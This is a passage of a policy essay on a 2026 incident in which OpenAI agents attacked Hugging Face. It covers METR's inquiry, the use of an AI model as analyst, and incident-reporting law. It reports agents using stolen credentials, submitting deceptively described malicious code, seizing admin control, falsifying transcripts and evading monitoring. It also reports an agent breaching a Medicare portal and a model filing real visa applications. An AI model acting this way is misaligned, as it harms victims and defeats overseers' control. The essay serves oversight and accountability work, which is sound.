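If OpenAI had kept the inquiry to the original two days, the published account would probably have described the group of agents as much simpler than it was, and it would have had no reliable figure for how many of the agents on the board joined the attack. Much of what the July attack shows about capability depends on how well the agents worked together, so a two-day inquiry could have misled readers on the most important point.

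### Using one of the suspects as an analyst

Many of the transcripts are millions of tokens long, so the collection probably contains billions. One person reading full-time would need about 25 years to read one billion. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents searched the transcripts, classified what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators checked where they could.

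Sol made serious mistakes. It missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. It once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk told The Indian Express that Sol was "very credulous".

For example, one of the July agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that Sol might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved it. A competent human investigator would have known that the other agents had no authority to approve it.

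METR worries that Sol may have presented the agents' reasoning and deception too charitably and exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated they were. If so, the report overstates capability and understates misconduct. These biases don't affect the evidence for the break-in, which Hugging Face recorded in its own logs. METR's judgement that the group achieved things no single agent could have is more vulnerable to them, since it rests largely on what Sol selected and summarised.

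Some of the report's best-known numbers also depend on how Sol applied a definition. The count of 700 attackers came from a search for agents that had attacked Hugging Face or done something clearly useful to the attack, such as looking online for exposed credentials, so some of them may never have touched Hugging Face's servers. METR's figure for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was at least 20%, compared with around 50% in earlier searches with looser criteria.

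The team ran twelve such searches over the full collection but didn't have time to use much of the results from three. One of those three was for agents evading automated security and monitoring. Its results would have been especially useful for judging capability, because an agent that can avoid detection has more time to do damage.

METR found no case of Sol lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed one. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, though he expects that to change as models improve. Future investigators could reduce the risk by having another developer's model check a sample of the work.

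Some transcripts stopped early, and resets of the agents' machines had erased parts of others. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the team estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks, the typical error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out.

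### Whether the inquiry was independent

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators, so it is hard to dismiss Shlegeris's criticism as hostility to the project.

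Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejected intellectual property as an excuse for limiting access. She pointed out that outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. That is a good argument for letting investigators see confidential material, but a weaker argument for letting them publish it.

MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter in which a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked for an independent investigation. Two other critics, Arnold and Llerena, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had needed OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams reports that they called for a federal body with powers like those of air-crash investigators.

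METR had anticipated some of this criticism. In a footnote, it explains that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew its inquiry might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but METR stands by its claims and conclusions.

The concern is reasonable as long as companies can refuse to let investigators in. If OpenAI had regretted its invitation, other developers might not have issued their own. But the same reasoning will apply to every inquiry that needs an invitation, so investigators will always have some reason to be gentle. Because METR admitted this, readers at least know where to be careful. This kind of pressure is more likely to affect a report's tone and emphasis than its counts.

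OpenAI had a great deal of control over which questions METR could answer, but it doesn't seem to have dictated the conclusions. METR contradicted the company on motive and disclosed that agents had falsified transcripts. According to Mother Jones, Cotra, one of the investigators, later wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That was her personal opinion, but OpenAI probably didn't want an investigator to publish it.

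An OpenAI spokesperson defended the arrangement, telling The Indian Express that it had set "an important precedent for the industry" and that the company would use what it learned to better support future investigations.

### What a full inquiry would need

METR had described a much more thorough investigation the day before it signed its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The investigators would try to explain the agents' motives and how training and working conditions had produced them.

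| What METR proposed | What it got from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to try to reproduce the behaviour | No use of the prototype, which made up about 95% of the attackers |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main board from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
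| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| For the deepest inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on site, with publication four weeks after the agreement |

The loss of the prototype was probably the most serious limitation. If METR had been able to use the prototype, it could have replayed the situation and changed one condition at a time to find out why the agents attacked. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

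METR had also recognised that narrower inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner. Its narrower inquiry at OpenAI corrected the public account of the motive within seven weeks of the attack, whereas a full investigation might have taken months.

OpenAI has allowed deeper access at other times, but with tighter limits on publication. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary in October. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers had no statement like the one at the top of the Hugging Face report.

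The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry were fairly open compared with those of an earlier review, which gave OpenAI more control. For that review, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval, according to its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025).

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced longer assessments by METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess, among other claims, that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, which is close to a question METR had to leave out in July. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

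Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

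Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint, noting that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's new assessment will be narrower than one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these points come from the published terms.

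METR is also investigating Anthropic's own incidents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than an organisation that takes no fee.

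## Who should decide what is shared

METR and Redwood could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited them in, and OpenAI then decided how much they could publish. Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report such an event. Instead of the developer, the party deciding what outsiders learn could be the victim, the maker of the flawed software, an outside investigator or a public authority. Each party lacks knowledge that another has and has reasons to withhold some information, so it is probably better to divide the decision than to give it to one of them.

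### What each party knows and wants

| | What it knows | Why it might hide something | Why it might publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, transcripts, number of runs, missed warnings | Lawsuits, trade secrets, a coming release | To advertise its models, or to tell the story first |
| Victim | What the intruder did on its own systems | Embarrassment, fear of losing customers | To warn others and explain itself to customers |
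| Software maker | The flaw, who runs the product, when a fix will be ready | Sales, and customers who haven't upgraded | To get customers to upgrade |
| Outside investigator | Whatever the developer lets it see | It needs the next invitation | Its reputation depends on finding things |
| Public authority | Reports from several companies, if they have to file them | Embarrassment about its own systems, hopes of attracting investment | To warn the public and justify new rules |

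Developers have made most of the decisions so far, and their record is uneven. When Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. Anthropic was more forthcoming about an incident with one of its models. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the practice copy didn't load, so it found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. A developer often has to report first, because nobody else knows that anything has happened, but it shouldn't decide alone what to leave out.

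Sometimes the victim is the first to disclose an incident, as Hugging Face did five days before OpenAI. The victim is the best source on what happened inside its own systems, but it can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, and it usually can't see the agent's instructions or reasoning.

JFrog decided when to name Artifactory as the server that OpenAI's agents had escaped through. That was reasonable, since JFrog knew when its fixes would be ready. But a software maker has no special knowledge of the agents' capabilities, so it should control only the release of details about the flaw, and only until a disclosure deadline passes.

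An outside investigator's say over what is shared depends on its contract. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of its talks. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

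A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic listed computing and training information among the things it considers too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Outsiders need some of these details to judge a capability claim.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a way around some of these arguments. An evaluator would test specific safety claims made by the developer and report publicly on whether they hold. A verdict on a claim reveals less than a transcript, so the developer has less to redact. This suits claims that a model can't do something, because a single success refutes them. But a developer may avoid making claims that an evaluator could refute.

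Outside evaluators also learn less from their access if employees are afraid to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn, and two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. California's AI safety law protects employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators.

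A public authority can compare reports from several companies and, where the law allows, demand information that a company would rather withhold. AISI announced its own July incident a week after finding it and gave the number of runs, but it already had the evidence because it had run the test itself. Most authorities depend on what companies send them, and may also have their own reasons to delay an announcement.

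### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026 (early on June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

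By August 12, OpenAI had recorded the breach during a review of past training and test runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff read the email almost 36 hours later. On September 15, they confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline. OpenAI found no evidence in its review that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

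OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said the company had not contacted ministers because staff thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts.

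Incomplete facts are a poor reason to delay telling a victim who can act without them. Services Australia could take a statistics portal offline without knowing why the agent had attacked. The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the break-in, at least 34 of them after OpenAI knew about it, and another attacker could have found and used it in that time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Kwon's own conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

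A legal deadline would have fixed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 72 hours of August 12, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, nearly four weeks sooner. But a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. Most of the delay also came before discovery when an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Better monitoring could shorten the time before discovery. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, which had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

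The government was slow as well. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19, nine days after OpenAI's email. On September 18, Services Australia's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. By then the portal had been offline for three days, and his staff were still checking their logs. Those checks may have justified a short wait, but a veto with no end date would also have let the government choose the most convenient time to disclose the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach later that month. The emails became public only on November 23, after a senator asked for them.

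### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union each have a law on reporting AI incidents. All three laws apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
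| What counts as an incident | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophe; some deception of the developer | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, plus a separate warning within 24 hours if life is at risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
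| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| What stays confidential | Individual reports | Companies file through a secure portal, but must publish their safety frameworks | Trade secrets and other protected information |
| Does it cover a breach during internal testing? | Yes, but only if the harm or deception is serious enough | The same | Disputed |
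| Does it treat a capability finding without harm as an incident? | No | No | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four types of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. Two of these involve death or injury, caused either by someone stealing or altering a model's weights or by a loss of control. The third is a catastrophic risk coming true, which means that a single event causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

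The fourth type requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour. The July agents fit this definition poorly because they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. California officials said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A developer can therefore lose control of hundreds of agents and learn that they have taken over another company's servers without having to report the incident to California.

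California's law excludes the attack, along with most test breaches, because of its harm requirement rather than because of where the agents were. The state's reporting form has to ask whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so the law clearly anticipates incidents with unreleased models.

A discovery that a model has dangerous abilities reaches the state by a different route. Before releasing a new model, a large developer has to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It also has to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, and the state keeps these summaries confidential. OpenAI never released the research prototype that led the July attack, so it did not have to publish a summary. If it assessed the prototype, California may have received a summary, but the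 public would not have seen it.

The state will tell the public little about the incidents that companies do report. The law exempts individual reports from California's public-records act, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information. Because there are so few large developers, it may be hard to say anything useful about an incident without revealing which developer was involved.

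New York uses almost the same definition as California but a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), this period starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. A company that keeps investigating until it is certain could therefore miss the deadline. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is very little for companies of this size. Illinois has a similar law, also from January, that adds independent audits. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the three states' shared definition, so New York's shorter deadline would probably not have produced a report about Hugging Face or Medicare.

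The European rules require more detailed reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the code of practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it have to report the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. They then have to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company that followed it would have reported the Hugging Face attack by about July 25.

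OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack, because it caused no death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

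The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official argued the Act starts to apply if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market. That is a sensible policy, since the victim is harmed whether or not the product was finished, but a court may find it hard to reconcile with the exemption. OpenAI would have trouble using the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when its agents joined the attack.

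### Official action in the autumn

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, less than a month after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies it had questioned. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office has not announced any violation. If the answers are also insufficient, it can test the models itself, which METR could not do with the prototype.

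In the United States, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, though no statute clearly supports this requirement. It put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process, Hoefer writes. A few days later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", which applies even if an AI agent affects nobody outside the company.

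The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It recommends that companies preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The June takeover of OpenAI's package server would clearly have qualified as a near miss, and reporting it could have brought outside scrutiny two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. So the American definition that best fits the July attack is in voluntary guidance, and the state laws with penalties mostly don't apply to that attack.

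The state laws give too little weight to AI near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts an event as an incident if it caused harm or could have. The Decoder reports that in May, before the Hugging Face attack, METR had documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. The main drawback is the volume of reports. A regulator that received a report of every failed attempt to open a forbidden file would soon stop reading them, so the law would need to limit the duty to serious breaches of containment or oversight.

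Congress could remove the state rules before they have had much effect. As of July, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* points out that the bill didn't make this override depend on the federal duties it would impose. If a court struck down those duties, companies might have no reporting rule at either the state or federal level.

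In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by the Medicare breach, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. One recommendation is to consider requiring companies to notify authorities of AI security incidents within set times, and another is to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm. These two could work against each other, because a company will be less willing to describe its failures promptly if the description could help convict it. Aviation dealt with a version of this problem decades ago.

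### What air-accident investigators do differently

Under international aviation rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, which courts and regulators handle separately. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the cause. In a lawsuit for damages, lawyers can use the underlying facts as evidence but not the board's conclusions. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part in the investigation because they know the aircraft, but they don't control the report. The board keeps cockpit recordings private and publishes a transcript of the relevant parts, which is a useful model for handling agents' transcripts.

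An AI investigator with similar powers would not have needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate, or its permission to publish 100 excerpts instead of 30. OpenAI's staff could also have explained more freely why they let the June test continue, because they would have been less afraid that the investigator's conclusions would be used against the company. California could still have sued, using OpenAI's logs and emails as evidence.

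The comparison with plane crashes fails in several ways. A crash is hard to hide, but the developer may be the only party that knows an agent has broken into something. Air investigators can take the wreckage, whereas AI evidence sits on the developer's computers, where routine repairs can erase it. OpenAI, for example, erased the agents' first message board when it rebuilt the package server in July. GovAI therefore recommends specifying which data developers must preserve.

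Air investigations often take a year or more, which is acceptable for an aircraft that will fly for decades. If an AI investigation took that long, the developer might have replaced the model several times before it ended. Publishing the findings is also riskier than in aviation, where explaining how a part cracked rarely helps anyone bring down a plane. An explanation of how an agent broke into a server can help someone repeat the attack.

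NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting near misses in aviation. Pilots and others can report their own mistakes to it, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. *AI incident reporting a regulatory review* notes claims that the system greatly reduced deaths in American aviation. Aircraft, training and air traffic control were improving over the same period, so it is hard to know how much the system contributed. An AI version could offer companies much less anonymity, because only a few companies could have been running 1,200 agents on an unreleased model, whereas thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake. It would probably work better for individual employees than for companies, provided the law protected employees from dismissal.

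### What happened with the bird flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the government to find a way to share those details with scientists who needed them.

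The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both in full after a delay. In March the board examined revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions had clarified the results, including how dangerous Fouchier's virus was to the ferrets. The government had also found no workable way to give the details only to approved scientists. Both papers came out in full that spring and summer.

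One lesson for AI is that a channel for confidential sharing has to exist before anyone needs it. The board's first recommendation depended on a channel that nobody had built, so in practice the only options were to publish in full or not at all. The reversal also suggests that a decision to withhold should be easy to revisit. The board changed its mind partly because it learned more about the experiments, as METR did when it received more transcripts.

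In AI, however, the pressure tends to be against publishing. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, and the board was there to restrain them. OpenAI already has many reasons to withhold details, so a board that could only recommend more withholding would add little. The flu board also had whole manuscripts, while an AI regulator may see only what the company chose to send. The flu papers described laboratory work that had harmed nobody, so a delay left no victim uninformed. No patch could make the flu methods safe, whereas most technical details in an AI incident become less dangerous once users have installed a fix.

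### Disclosure in stages

Incident reports can be published in stages, with a different party deciding at each stage whether to share the disputed details. Existing laws and coordinated disclosure already include some parts of this process.

| Stage | When | What it contains | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to victims and the public | Victims at once; the public within about 72 hours of discovery | What happened, who may be affected, what they should do, what the developer doesn't yet know | The developer writes it, but can't delay it to finish investigating |
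| Confidential technical file | Within about two weeks, with updates | Prompts, transcripts, number of runs, budgets, missed warnings, details of the flaw | The authority decides what it needs; victims receive the parts that concern them |
| Full public report | After fixes are available, with a fixed latest date | Causes, harm, success rates, failed attempts, a description of each redaction | An investigator writes or checks it; the authority settles disputes about redactions |

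The software maker would control the details of the flaw until the usual deadline. A victim could ask for a few days to close a hole before the public notice appears, but could not block the notice.

OpenAI came fairly close to meeting the first and last stages in July and August. It published a notice one day after realising that its agents were responsible, and a full report 37 days later. The confidential stage was the weakest. If an authority had held the complete file, it could have told the public what share of the agents attacked without releasing any transcripts. It could also have checked METR's assurance that no redaction mattered to its conclusions. In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI was nearly a month late for the first stage.

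California already has a redaction rule that would suit the public report. When a company removes something from its published safety documents, it must describe the type of information removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The rule doesn't cover incident reports, but a legislature could easily add them.

The authority that holds the file may become too friendly with the companies, a problem known as regulatory capture. This is a serious risk when governments want AI investment and have few experts of their own. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC. Giving the file to more than one body, such as a regulator and a separately funded investigator, would help. So would requiring public reasons for keeping anything secret past the deadline.

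Leaks are another danger, because a collection of attack methods from every major developer would be a target for spies and criminals. Governments can't claim that their own systems are safe, because one of OpenAI's agents broke into a Medicare portal with an attack that Kwon called "not super-sophisticated". The authority should collect as little dangerous material as it can. Developers could be ordered to preserve working attack code on their own premises, where investigators could inspect it, and the authority would hold only a hash of the logs. This protects the secrets better than a central archive, but it only works if investigators have a legal right to enter the developer's premises.

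Critics could fairly say that embarrassing facts will stay confidential. California's reports are already exempt from public-records requests, and the state alleges that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of its losses of control. A fixed publication date is the best protection, because it shifts the burden of argument from the public to the company or authority that wants secrecy. The authority could also publish the number of reports from each company every few months while keeping the details confidential.

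Fear of lawsuits will still make some companies say less, as Hoefer warns. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies limited legal protection for early and honest reports. As in aviation, the protection should cover the report's conclusions, not the conduct it describes. It should also lapse if the company left out something important. Otherwise, a company could get protection while reporting only part of what happened.

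Agencies may be too slow. Services Australia took a day and a half to open the email about its own portal, even though its cybersecurity staff check that inbox daily. The developer should therefore have to warn victims directly, rather than through a regulator, and confirm that a person has received the warning. The publication deadline should also apply whether or not the agency has finished its review. An overworked agency might then miss a detail that should be withheld, so the software maker would need the right to request a short extension on technical grounds. That risk seems smaller than the one in the Medicare case, where a flaw stayed open for weeks while the company that knew about it was still gathering facts.
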